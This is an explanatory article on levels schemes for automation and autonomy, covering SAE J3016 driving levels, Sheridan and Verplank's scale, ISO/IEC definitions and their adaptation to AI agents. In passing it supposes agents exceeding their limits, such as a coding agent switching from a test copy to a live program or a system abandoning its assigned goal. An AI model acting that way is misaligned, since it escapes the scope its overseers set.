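# Automation and autonomy in levels schemes for AI systems: how the labels are defined, misread and used in policy

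## What levels schemes are and where they came from

Many new cars have a highway feature that steers to stay in the lane and adjusts speed to keep a steady distance from the vehicle ahead. The driver must watch the road throughout and take over immediately when necessary, because the feature cannot recognize or respond to everything that happens on a road. Some carmakers have sold these features under names that suggest the car drives itself, such as Tesla's "Autopilot". Engineers class these features as "Level 2" on a scale from 0 to 5, which means the person behind the wheel is still the driver.

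That scale is an example of a levels scheme, a numbered or named series of categories for sorting systems by automation (how much of a task a machine performs), autonomy (how far it decides for itself what to do), or both. The 0-to-5 scale comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard usually known by its number, J3016. SAE International, a society of engineers, lists several uses for it. The scale is meant to give engineers a common framework for technical requirements and lawmakers a way to state which systems a rule covers. Some US states have set the threshold for an "autonomous" vehicle at roughly Level 3. A prospective buyer should also be able to tell from the level what a feature leaves to the driver.

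Companies have also begun to apply levels to their own software. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels for deciding how freely AI systems at the oil company ExxonMobil may act, and works through the case of a data engineering system already in use there.

### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

Researchers usually credit the idea to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied remotely operated undersea vehicles in the 1970s. Their *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) reviewed how a human operator and a computer could work together on jobs such as searching underwater and recovering objects. According to *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), Sheridan and Verplank thought that nobody yet had a robot that could do all this alone or knew how to build one. Their levels listed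 the options between human control and full autonomy, which could provide some of the benefits of an autonomous machine without requiring one.

Each level describes how a person and a computer divide a decision. Suppose the decision is how a mechanical arm should grip a valve. At Level 1 the operator chooses the grip with no help from the computer. At Level 5 the computer proposes one grip and carries it out if the operator approves. At Level 6 the computer goes ahead unless the operator vetoes the grip within a limited time. From Level 7 upward the computer acts without waiting for the operator, and the levels differ mainly in how much it tells the operator. At Level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the operator.

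Most later readers met the scale as a list with one line per level. The original was a three-page table with separate columns for the person's part and the computer's part. Its title limited the levels to "a single elemental decisive step", a restriction the list left out. Johnson and colleagues complain that researchers then applied the levels to every activity of complex systems and of whole teams of people and machines. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the published levels more seriously than he expected. With Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, he also refined the scheme by relating the ten levels to four kinds of work: acquiring information, analyzing it, deciding and acting.

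The terminology also changed. Sheridan and Verplank's title uses the term "levels of automation", but by 2011 Johnson and colleagues were discussing the scale as the usual source of the "levels of autonomy" concept in robotics. Official engineering guidance kept the older term. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter in the US aviation regulator's design standard for equipment that people operate, includes a table listing levels of automation from high to low.

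### The six driving levels

SAE International first issued J3016 in January 2014 and prepared the April 2021 edition jointly with the International Organization for Standardization. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024) describes how the standard grew over its first ten years. The standard began as a shared technical vocabulary, and later editions devoted more space to the people in and around driving automation systems, including the staff who run fleets of driverless vehicles or assist them remotely.

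J3016 separates the levels by asking which parts of driving the system takes over, and whether it works only under certain operating conditions, meaning limits of place, speed, weather and the like. (J3016's own term for these limits is "operational design domain".) In simplified form, SAE International divides the work as follows:

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over on failure | Limited operating conditions? |
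|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | Driver and system; the system does one of the two | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 2: Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 3: Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person standing by | Yes |
| 4: High driving automation | System | System | System | Yes |
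| 5: Full driving automation | System | System | System | No |

The levels are based only on what a system does on a sustained basis. Automatic emergency braking alone does not raise a car above Level 0, because it intervenes for a moment and then leaves the driving to the driver.

The most important change for the driver is between Levels 2 and 3. SAE International calls Level 1 and 2 systems "driver support features" and reserves the term "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5. A Level 2 feature steers, accelerates and brakes, so it may look much like a Level 3 system to a passenger. But it detects only some of the events that call for a response, and the driver must notice and respond to the rest, whether or not a warning sounds. A Level 3 system performs the entire driving task while it is on. The person in the driver's seat may stop supervising it but must be ready to respond if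 it issues a request to take over, for instance because it is about to leave the conditions it is designed for. The system can keep driving for at least several seconds after the request.

At Level 4 the person becomes a passenger. If a Level 4 highway system reaches the end of the highway and the passenger is asleep, the system brings the car to a safe stop by itself. A Level 5 system can drive without human help on any road and in any weather that a typically skilled human driver could reasonably manage, which excludes flooded roads and white-out snowstorms.

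The word "self-driving" blurs these distinctions, and SAE International advises against using it. Some people use it for a car with no driver present, others for a car in which nobody on board is doing the driving, and still others for a car whose system performs any part of the driving, which includes a car with the Level 2 highway feature.

Readers can also misread a level number when it is given without its conditions. The level applies to the feature in use, not to the car, so one car may have Level 1 cruise control and a Level 3 system for traffic jams. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do, and SAE International concedes that no set of tests could conclusively verify that level. The roles in the table are also set by the design, so a driver who looks at a phone while cruise control is running still has the role of driver, despite neglecting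 it.

A higher-level system is not always harder to build. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, because barriers keep other traffic out and the route never changes. A Level 3 system that handles mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is much harder to build. SAE International therefore holds that an accurate description of any feature from Level 1 to Level 4 must include both its level and its operating conditions.

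J3016 counts steering, speed control, watching the road and planning maneuvers as parts of the driving task, but not choosing a destination or deciding whether and when to travel. Those decisions fall outside the scale, and even in a Level 5 car the user chooses the destination.

### From cars to AI agents

An assistive tool supports a person who still does the task or supervises it. A grammar checker, for example, marks a doubtful phrase and offers a correction, and the writer decides whether to accept it. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing and taking actions with software tools. For example, a research agent given a question picks its own search terms, opens pages, follows up some of what it finds, drops the rest, and returns a report.

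Programming tools have moved from assistance toward agency within a few years. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) describes how they began as autocomplete, which suggested code to a programmer, and developed into systems that navigate a whole project, edit its files and run its tests. They are still called "coding assistants". Companies also define "agent" differently. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, which stresses that the system accomplishes tasks independently on the user's behalf, with Anthropic's, which stresses that a language model directs its own process and use of tools.

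Many AI systems fall somewhere between a plain tool and an independent agent, so a graded scale is appealing, and the driving levels in J3016 offered a ready-made one. Liu and colleagues write that J3016 shows how such a scale can anchor both regulation and industry practice in a safety-critical field. They see an analogous scheme in "Levels of AGI", which Morris and colleagues published in 2023. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. The proposal includes a series of autonomy levels that runs from AI as a "tool" to AI as an "agent".

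Others borrowed directly from the car scale. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted J3016 to AI agents in a 2025 scale that Lassiter and Bent reproduce. At the second of its five levels, a person must stay engaged and ready to take control at any time, much like the driver of a Level 2 car. Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) instead ranks agents by the role left to the user. *Data Agents* (2026) names J3016 as the inspiration for its six levels, L0 to L5, for systems that manage and analyze data.

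*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (October 2026), for example, applies the driving levels to a company's information systems. Its scheme replaces a car's operating conditions with the range of situations in which a policy is valid, and replaces pulling over with returning the system to an earlier stable state.

Adapting J3016's levels to AI agents takes some invention, because J3016 rests on a fixed definition of driving. It lists the parts of the task and specifies who performs each one. No comparable list exists for everything a user may ask of a general-purpose agent, so whoever designs a scale for agents has to decide what counts as the whole task and what it means to take over when something fails. Readers therefore learn less from an AI agent's level number than from a car's, unless the task and the limits are stated with it.

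The main criticism of these schemes is that many of them, often titled "levels of autonomy", use one scale for both how much of a task a machine performs and how far it decides for itself what to do. A buyer or lawmaker who sees only the level may then think a machine decides for itself when it has only taken over more of the work.

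## What automation and autonomy mean, and how they differ

A machine automates a task when it performs all or part of the work that a person would otherwise do. Cruise control automates one part of driving, and a dishwasher automates most of the washing-up. SAE International, drawing on the *Oxford English Dictionary*, similarly defines automation as the use of electronic or mechanical devices to replace human labor. Because these definitions depend only on how work is divided between person and machine, a simple timer can automate a task just as a robot can.

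Other definitions are narrower. ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), is the international standard vocabulary for AI. It defines an "automated" system as one that functions without human intervention under specified conditions. Read strictly, this excludes a Level 2 highway feature, which depends on a driver to watch and correct it. ISO (2022) uses slightly looser wording in its vocabulary for autonomous ships, where automatic equipment "can function" without human control, so it remains automatic even when someone chooses to run it by hand.

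*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) quotes NASA's definitions, in which automation follows "a pre-planned set of instructions" and autonomy is the capacity to achieve goals independently of external control. These definitions suit a spacecraft that runs through a list of commands, but they suit AI software less well. When a language model summarizes a contract for a lawyer, nobody has planned its steps in advance. It doesn't act independently either, because the lawyer requests and checks every summary. The tool is therefore arguably neither automated nor autonomous by NASA's definitions, although by the broader definition it clearly automates part of the lawyer's work, since it replaces some of the lawyer's labor.

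### Three meanings of autonomy

Critics of levels schemes use "autonomy" to mean how far a system decides for itself, while many writers use it to mean the absence of people. There is also a big difference between a system that decides what to do and one that only decides how to do it.

Suppose a company wants to track its sales. A script that emails the same chart every Monday operates without human involvement. An agent asked to find out why sales fell in March also chooses the means, since it decides which records to open and which explanations to check. A system that dropped the sales question and started cutting the company's electricity use without being asked would be choosing its own goal.

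According to *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, robotics researchers broadly understand autonomy as the ability to operate without a human operator for a long period. Lassiter and Bent similarly describe an AI agent's autonomy as independence from human intervention or guidance. The Monday script meets the robotics definition because it can run untouched for years.

*What is an intelligent system?* (2020) defines autonomy in terms of means. An agent is autonomous with respect to a task T if it can translate a user's request to perform T into a sequence of actions ⟨a₁, a₂, …, aₖ⟩ that fulfills the request, without the user stepping in. The Monday script might also meet this definition, if looking up a fixed list of actions counts as translating. *Autonomous Systems* (2018) is stricter and requires the agent to achieve its goals by its own means while adapting to changes in its environment.

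In this sense, a system can be autonomous even when a human sets its goal. bidt's *autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from a Bavarian research institute, quotes a US government framework for unmanned vehicles. Under the framework's definition, the vehicle senses, plans and decides, while a human operator or another system gives it its goals.

Philosophers tend to define autonomy more strictly than engineers do. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) traces the word to *nomos*, the Greek for law. An autonomous being in this strict sense prescribes the rules that govern its own actions, whereas an automaton follows movements that someone else programmed. Some philosophers therefore object when engineers call machines "autonomous" merely because they run without direct human intervention. In many traditions autonomy also brings responsibility, because those who determine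 their own actions have to justify them. According to the essay, it is uncertain whether software could ever be autonomous in that sense.

Systems can have more or less freedom to choose the means to a goal. *Balancing Autonomy and Alignment* (Händler, 2023) classifies systems in which several language-model agents split up a job that a user has set. At the low end of its autonomy scale, the system follows mechanisms that its developers fixed in advance. In the middle it adapts, and at the high end the agents organize the work themselves. The scheme uses the label "rule-driven automation" for systems with the lowest levels of both autonomy and responsiveness to users. Software performs the tasks at every level of autonomy, but the levels differ in how far it also decides how to break the goal down, which agent gets which part, and how to combine the results.

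In a 2013 article on myths about autonomous systems, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues distinguished self-directedness (freedom from outside control) from self-sufficiency (the ability to take care of oneself). For example, a firm could let an agent prepare a tax return however it chooses even if the agent lacks the skill to finish one, or make a highly skilled agent follow an accountant's procedure line by line. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (2026) summarizes a related account by the human factors researcher David Kaber, who denies that autonomy is a higher level of automation. Kaber says autonomy requires viability, independence and self-governance, and assesses these by what a system demands of its environment, the people working with it and the protocols for its task.

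Whether something is a means or a goal depends on the point of view. The sales agent may decide to build a clean table of customers first. The table is then a goal the agent chose, but it is only a means relative to the user's request. So a claim that a system is autonomous is incomplete until it specifies with respect to what. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) makes the general point that automation is a property of the object alone, while autonomy is relational.

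*Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy* builds the relation into a formula. A system is autonomous with respect to a set of goals G, under a set of uncertainties U, if it can achieve those goals by itself despite those uncertainties. Its level of autonomy L is then the product of two measures:

L = m(G) × m(U)

Here m(G) measures the set of goals and m(U) the set of uncertainties. A delivery robot that can handle rain and crowds has a larger U than one that needs empty corridors, so it has a higher level of autonomy even though both deliver the same parcels. The formula is hard to apply more widely because there is no obvious unit for comparing "deliver parcels" with "file tax returns". It also takes the goals as given, so a system does not raise its L by choosing them itself.

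### The top level in ISO/IEC 22989

ISO/IEC defines an autonomous system as one that can modify its intended domain of use or its goal "without external intervention, control or oversight". The opposite is a "heteronomous" system, which is constrained by such intervention, control or oversight.

Section 5.13 of the standard relates these two terms to automation. An adapted version of its table appears in a later international report on safety, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). In simplified form, its levels are:

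| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Can modify its operating domain or its goals without external intervention, control or oversight |
| Full automation | Performs its entire mission without external intervention |
| High automation | Performs parts of its mission without external intervention |
| Conditional automation | Performs a specific job on a sustained basis, with an external agent ready to take over |
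| Partial automation | Fully automates some sub-functions, while an external agent keeps control of the system |
| Assistance | Assists an operator |
| No automation | Nothing; the operator fully controls the system |

A fully automated system is still heteronomous, meaning that it is governed from outside. It could complete its whole mission without human intervention, but to be autonomous it would also need the power to change the mission or the domain. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* describes an aviation scale with a similar top end, where "autonomous" is one step above "fully automated".

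Ordinary AI agents would therefore rank below the top level. ISO/IEC defines an AI agent as an "automated" entity that senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve its goals. It defines an AI system as one that produces outputs for human-defined objectives.

The AI Standards Hub's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a summary of a companion standard, describes heteronomous systems as ranging from no external control to direct control. This seems to conflict with the definition of heteronomy as operating under external constraint. The two are consistent if the constraint can be the system's goal, since a machine that runs unattended is still bound by a purpose it cannot change. But the definition does not say this explicitly.

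"Capable" is awkward too, because it covers what a system is able to do, whether or not its owner permits it. If a coding agent is told to work only on a test copy of a program but has the technical means to switch to the live version, it is unclear whether it already counts as autonomous. One could reply that an agent that strays leaves its *intended* domain without changing what anyone intended. That reply is harder to make about the table, which has "operating domain" instead.

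Readers can also overlook the definition's part about goals. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) quotes ISO/IEC's definition as an example of defining autonomy as the absence of human oversight. Under ISO/IEC's wording, a system that nobody oversees is not autonomous unless it can also change its goal or its domain.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) proposes a different test: whether anyone retains authority over the agent's pursuit of its goals. If an owner writes the goals and can still revoke or override them, the agent is "delegated". If the owner writes the same goals but gives up that authority, the agent is autonomous, even though it never chose or changed a goal. The two agents might behave identically for months. The test suits questions of accountability because it depends on what people can still do about the agent.

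### SAE International's case against "autonomous"

J3016, the driving standard, lists "autonomous" among its deprecated terms. SAE International gives several reasons, and they are not equally good.

According to its history of the word, researchers in robotics and AI long used "autonomous" for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently. Usage then casually broadened from decision-making to everything a system does, until "autonomous" meant the same as "automated". Some people now reserve the word for Level 5, while others apply it to every level.

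Writers use "autonomy" inconsistently, and specialists too have long used it loosely enough to include simple automation. *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute* (2007), published seven years before the first edition of J3016, discussed a definition from research on software agents. It required only that an agent act without direct intervention by humans or other agents and control its own actions and internal state, so a simple thermostat qualified. A 2012 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, also combined the two ideas. As *Robots and humans as co-workers?* (2015) quotes it, autonomy lets an action be "automatic or, within programmed boundaries, 'self-governing'". A word can change meaning and remain useful, but readers cannot tell which meaning of "autonomy" a writer has in mind.

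SAE International also objects that "autonomous" obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside entities for important functions, such as collecting data. It accepts that a system may be autonomous if it performs all its functions independently and self-sufficiently, but says a system that depends on communication or cooperation with others should be considered "cooperative" instead.

On this argument, a car that relies on a roadside transmitter to learn that the light ahead is about to turn red is cooperative rather than autonomous, even if it alone decides when to brake. But the argument is about self-sufficiency and leaves open who makes the decisions. Human drivers depend on traffic lights and road signs, and nobody doubts their autonomy. By the same argument, an AI agent would not be autonomous if it ran on a company's remote servers or needed web search to do its job. What a product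 depends on still matters, because a car or an agent that loses its connection may stop working, but a system can be both cooperative and autonomous. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* uses a taxonomy that places "cooperative" systems at a higher level of autonomy than "adaptable" ones.

The last reason comes from law, where autonomy means the capacity for self-governance. SAE International argues that even the most advanced automated driving systems are not self-governing, because they follow algorithms and otherwise obey users' commands.

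The argument that software can't be autonomous because it runs on algorithms is too broad. All software runs on algorithms, and so would any future software that picked its own goals, so the argument would rule out autonomy for every possible computer program, whatever it did.

The part about commands is stronger, but it needs some qualification even for cars. SAE International describes a Level 4 system that delays handing over the driving in a tight curve, or in a fast convoy with gaps too small for a human driver to manage safely. *What is an intelligent system?* adds that an autonomous system may reject a request that conflicts with goals its developer built in. For example, a passenger cannot order the car to ignore traffic laws. Neither case amounts to self-governance, because the car delays or refuses a command only as its developer designed it to. Similarly, software may select the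 times, routes and even destinations for a driverless taxi fleet, but it does so for purposes that a human dispatcher or a dispatching company defines.

So the conclusion holds if autonomy means choosing one's own goals, but not if it means choosing how to achieve a goal, since a system can do that while taking orders. The Defense Science Board held that human operators supervise all autonomous systems at some level.

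By SAE International's reasoning, almost no AI agent would be autonomous, because agents normally start from a user's request. That conflicts with common usage. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) treats autonomy as a key property in all definitions of AI agents. (Lassiter and Bent note an older tradition in which something could be an agent without pursuing goals independently.) Car engineers lose little by giving up the word, since J3016 already divides the driving task between person and system. People who write about general-purpose agents still need a word to distinguish an agent that works out its own plan from a script that runs on a schedule.

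### Four test cases

The table applies the definitions to four machines and shows where they disagree. The last column uses the most natural reading of ISO/IEC's levels, and on that reading none of the four reaches "autonomy".

| System | Operates without people? | Chooses the means? | Chooses its goal? | ISO/IEC level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No | Full automation |
| Airport people mover | Yes, apart from control-room staff | Barely | No | Full or high automation |
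| Coding agent that needs approval for every command | No | Yes, subject to a veto | No | Partial automation |
| Agent that works alone for hours on a given goal | Yes | Yes | No | Full or high automation |

*Autonomous Systems* classes a thermostat as automated but not autonomous, because an explicit controller makes its decisions for a fixed set of goals. The householder picks 20 degrees, and the device switches the heating on or off. Under the robotics definition, though, it is autonomous, because it runs for months without an operator. A thermostat that learns when the house is usually empty, and lowers the heating then, is harder to classify. It now picks the temperature, which the householder used to do, so it has a little more freedom in how it pursues its goals. But it cannot choose the goals themselves, comfort and low bills, which the manufacturer set.

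A driverless train between airport terminals shows most clearly how automation and autonomy differ. It is fully automated in that it replaces all of a driver's labor, but it has little autonomy because the track fixes its route and a program fixes its stops, leaving almost nothing to decide. A navigation app that picks among a thousand routes across a city arguably makes more choices, although it does none of the driving.

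How autonomous a system is also depends on what counts as part of it. The safety report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted advises readers to consider a system's components, and for railways it mentions onboard, floor and control-room equipment. If a control-room computer sets the train's departure time, the train alone decides even less, but the train and the computer together decide somewhat more. In a NASA technology taxonomy, autonomous systems may combine humans and machines and need not be unmanned. A crewed spacecraft could therefore be autonomous, provided it achieves its goals without outside control.

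A programmer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent reads the error message, opens some files, concludes that a date is in the wrong format and proposes a command. Nothing runs until the programmer agrees. By the standard of operating without people, this agent scores close to zero. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalog for assessing AI applications, has a "human control" level for applications that serve purely for assistance and cannot initiate further actions without the user's confirmation. The agent does need confirmation, but "assistance" understates its role, because the programmer may have contributed nothing to the plan.

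*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* separates autonomy from "agency". Whether an agent seeks approval mainly affects its autonomy, while whether it changes things through software tools affects its agency. An agent can therefore have more agency and less autonomy than a background program that runs large volumes of calculations unsupervised.

Requiring approval restricts what the agent is permitted to do without changing its capability. If the programmer switches approvals off, the same agent moves to the other end of the scale. Counting approvals can also overstate how much a person decides, because a tired programmer may approve two hundred commands without reading them.

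Suppose a programmer tells an AI agent to move a program to a new database, and the agent works through the night without help. It sets dozens of intermediate goals and chooses how to meet them, all within a project the programmer chose. By SAE International's reasoning, the agent is not self-governing, because it is carrying out a command. If its language model runs on remote servers, it is also cooperative, because it depends on an outside system.

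*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* classifies the agent as delegated as long as somebody has the authority to override it, even if that person is asleep. If the owner permanently gave up that authority, the agent would immediately become autonomous, even though its goal and the half-finished database would be unchanged.

### When autonomy just means few people

Many engineers would find these distinctions unnecessary. An essay in War on the Rocks, an outlet that covers defense and security, defines autonomy in its simplest form as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input. In *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, an application can act "fully autonomously" even though a person sets the destination. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Autonomy*, part of a scheme for classifying technologies, uses a scale from "manual" to "machine only". BSI (2024), the British standards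 body, defines autonomy as a characteristic on a scale of human oversight and control. People who use the word this way are describing how much a human is involved, so they have not confused that with the system's freedom to decide.

Their usage is easier to apply, because anyone can count how often a person steps in, or how many hours pass in between. Establishing whether a system "chose" something is much harder. The count also helps determine how many staff have to watch the system. Similarly, in NASA's taxonomy, the purpose of autonomy technology is to let a system achieve goals independently of external control, and not primarily to make it adaptive or "smart". The stricter definitions exclude the thermostat, the driverless taxi and the overnight coding agent alike, so they can't be used to distinguish between these systems.

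Within a field whose members share the definition, then, the word may cause no confusion, but outside it the word is more likely to be misunderstood. The *War on the Rocks* essay defines autonomy simply, yet it also says that "autonomy" means many things to many people and that writers' levels of autonomy rarely agree. The simple definition is also very close to ISO/IEC's definition of "automated", which is functioning without human intervention under specified conditions, and if both words mean that, one of them is redundant.

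BSI avoids this by treating automation as something that can make autonomy possible, because people can oversee a machine less as it takes over more of a task. This distinction is coherent and handles the approval setting well, since switching approvals off reduces oversight without changing the machine's share of the work. It is less useful for separating the thermostat from the overnight coding agent. Nobody is watching either of them, but only the agent might find a solution its owner had never thought of, or delete a database the owner wanted to keep.

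## Why a single scale invites misreading

A company choosing between an AI product advertised as Level 3 and another advertised as Level 4 will probably assume that the Level 4 product is better, that it operates at Level 4 in everything it does, that somebody has tested it, and that the levels measure one thing. Critics of levels schemes object to each of these assumptions, and the objections are independent. For example, a scale could measure only one thing and still give buyers the false impression that higher is better.

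Some of the critics' best evidence is in J3016 itself, where SAE International included several warnings about the driving levels.

### Several dimensions in one number

Section 6 of SAE International's J3016 describes the division of work between driver and system as "orthogonal" to the operating conditions, so either can vary without the other. Adaptive cruise control might work only at high speeds, only at low speeds or at all speeds, and the driver's share of the work would be the same. "For simplicity", the standard "collapses these two axes into a single set of levels".

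The steps on SAE International's driving automation scale do not all measure the same thing. From Level 0 to Level 4, each step gives the system more of the work. At Level 4 the system already does all of it, so the step to Level 5 only removes the limits on where and when it can drive. SAE International's remedy is to quote the operating conditions along with the level. This works only if people do it, and a number is much easier to quote than a list of roads, speeds and weather.

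The scale also hides how the person's role changes, because the number goes up by one at each level whether or not the role changes. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a one-page summary from the US road safety regulator, describes Levels 4 and 5 with the same phrase, "system drives, you ride". The person's role also stays the same from Level 1 to Level 2, but at Level 3 the person may stop watching the road.

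Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, likewise object that J3016 combines what a system can do, and where, with what the human is responsible for. Their paper also suggests that the scheme is hard to apply, because it places lane keeping assistance at Level 1, while SAE International excludes the feature from the scale because it intervenes only momentarily.

Scales for AI agents also measure different things. Lassiter and Bent found that published autonomy levels are based on three different things: the tasks the agent performs, the agent's role toward the user, and the user's role toward the agent. A Level 3 agent on one scale therefore can't be compared with a Level 3 agent on another. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) uses separate scales for human control and for the agent's operational reach, partly because approval does not make an action reversible.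 For example, a manager's approval does not make a deleted customer database easier to restore.

### How the weights decide the ranking

Combining several dimensions into one number requires deciding how much each dimension counts. For example, one could give the airport people mover and the coding agent that needs approval for every command illustrative scores from 1 to 5 on the share of the task they do, their freedom from approval and their choice of means.

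| System | Share of task | Freedom from approval | Choice of means | Equal weights | Weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People mover | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3.67 | 2.6 |
| Coding agent | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |

With equal weights, the people mover scores (5 + 5 + 1) / 3 = 3.67 and the coding agent scores (4 + 1 + 4) / 3 = 3.0. If choice of means counts for 60 percent and the other two dimensions for 20 percent each, the scores become:

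People mover: 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6

Coding agent: 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.4

The order has reversed although neither machine has changed. If the first two dimensions share the remaining weight equally, the coding agent scores higher than the people mover once choice of means counts for more than 5/11 (about 45 percent) of the total weight.

Both sets of weights are defensible. A manager who wants to know how many staff a system will need cares mostly about the first two dimensions, while a security officer who worries about unexpected actions cares more about the third. The weights have no effect on how two systems rank only when one scores at least as high as the other on every dimension. Levels described in words have the same problem, because the author still has to decide whether a system that does much of the task but can't choose how ranks above or below one that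 does little of it but can.

A similar reversal appears in a published scale. Presgraves (2026), in *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, rated six AI systems from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, such as forming goals and keeping memories between sessions. The first version of the scale gave each system one score per dimension. Presgraves then noticed that this score combined what a system does while working for a user with what it does while idle, and began scoring the two separately. The coding agent Claude Code averaged higher than ChatGPT while working, 2.29 to 1.57, but ChatGPT, which can carry out scheduled research between tasks, averaged higher while idle, 0.86 to 0.57.

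Presgraves does not merge the two averages and leaves open how to weight them. One natural choice would be to weight them by time, but then which product ranked higher would depend on the user. Claude Code would score 1.00 and ChatGPT 1.04 for someone who left both idle for 18 hours a day, compared with 1.43 and 1.21 for someone who kept them busy half the day.

These ratings are weak evidence about the products, because Presgraves was the only rater, scored five of the six systems from public documentation and similar sources, and developed the sixth, which ranked highest. But the arithmetic would work the same way with better ratings.

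### Whether a higher number is better

On a nominal scale, the numbers are only names, like those of bus routes. An ordinal scale ranks things but doesn't measure the gaps between them, so first and second place in a race could be a second or an hour apart. Taking an average normally requires equal gaps as well, like those between degrees on a thermometer. Presgraves concedes that nobody has established equal gaps between the levels of the Autonomous Agency Scale, or equal weights for its dimensions, so its averages look more precise than they are.

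In section 8.3 of J3016, SAE International calls the driving levels "nominal, rather than ordinal". The numbers don't rank the levels by merit, technical sophistication or order of deployment, so Level 4 isn't "better" than Level 2. J3016 also rules out fractional levels such as 2.5 and describing a very capable Level 3 feature as a "partial" Level 4.

SAE International is right that a higher driving level isn't necessarily better. A Level 3 system, for example, should give up control as soon as the driver asks, while a Level 4 system may delay, and some drivers will prefer Level 3. But the levels are still ordinal with respect to the system's share of the work. At each step up to Level 4, the system does everything it did before and something more, so swapping the numbers 1 and 4 would lose information. PAVE's *Safe Autonomy*, a proposal for simpler categories from a campaign for public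 education about automated vehicles, describes the scale more accurately than SAE does. It says that higher numbers mean more control authority, but that the progression isn't linear and a higher level isn't necessarily safer.

Companies nevertheless use the numbers as a ranking. Kim and colleagues reproduce promotional material in which the suppliers ZF and Mobileye advertise "L2+" systems, a label some manufacturers use for features that let drivers take their hands off the wheel. The plus sign suggests something close to Level 3, but the driver's duties are still those of Level 2. The Next Web's *SAE's vehicle automation classification system is bunk* (2021) quotes the researcher Liza Dixon, who cited section 8.3 to argue that the levels are not a "race" and that terms like "L2+" are meaningless.

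Marketing departments are only partly to blame for the misreading. A sequence that runs from "no driving automation" to "full driving automation" looks like a path toward a goal, and J3016's warning against reading it that way appears on page 36 of 41. SAE International has also encouraged this reading. Its article *SAE updates J3016 automated driving graphic* (2019) introduced a consumer chart meant to explain how the features at each level relate to "consumers' increased safety and convenience", and described Level 5 as "full vehicle autonomy", even though J3016 advises against the word "autonomous".

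Kim and colleagues conclude that future schemes should either avoid numbers or make it much clearer that the categories are not ranked by merit. ISO lists the edition it published with SAE International as due for revision, which may be an opportunity to make this change.

The same mistake is easy to make with AI agents. A bank that wants an employee to approve every payment should choose an agent that waits for approval, which most autonomy scales would place at a low level. A purchasing manager who assumes that a higher level is better might pay extra for an agent that makes payments by itself, and then have to switch that ability off.

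### One function at one moment

A driving level applies to a feature, not to the whole car, so a commuter could pass through five of the six levels in one trip. The car might offer cruise control (Level 1), highway assistance (Level 2), a traffic jam system (Level 3) and automated valet parking (Level 4), and the commuter might drive the rest of the way by hand (Level 0). SAE International gives nearly the same list in section 8.4 and adds that the same hardware and software may deliver all four features. An advertisement that called this "a Level 4 car" would be accurate only about the valet parking.

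For this reason SAE International recommends against the phrase "automated vehicle". It prefers "Level 4 ADS-equipped vehicle" for a car that has a Level 4 automated driving system (ADS) and "Level 4 ADS-operated vehicle" for a car that the system is currently driving.

Giving each feature of a car its own level is workable because the features operate one at a time, but AI agents often perform several functions at once. For example, an agent that answers a shop's email might sort incoming messages without asking anyone, draft refunds that an employee must approve, and have no access to customers' passwords. All three arrangements apply at the same time, so any single level would misdescribe at least two of them, and an average might misdescribe all three.

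One answer is to keep the levels but assign them function by function. *Designing by Degree* tested this idea on an uncrewed naval vessel. Domain experts compared three ways of applying its framework, which extends an eight-level NASA scale. Two used the same level throughout, and the third used different levels at different stages of a decision. The experts found that the third best matched operational, regulatory and technological realities. Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, also chooses the level separately for each function, such as guidance or object recognition, and allows it to shift as needs change.

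This objection is to assigning one level to a whole product, and many people who design with levels agree with it. A list that gives a separate level for each of ten functions is more accurate than one number, but few buyers will read it.

### Assigned levels and measured levels

According to the title of section 8.2 of J3016, driving levels are "assigned, rather than measured" and reflect the manufacturer's design intent. A level therefore can't be checked with a meter, the way the wattage stated on a lamp's box can.

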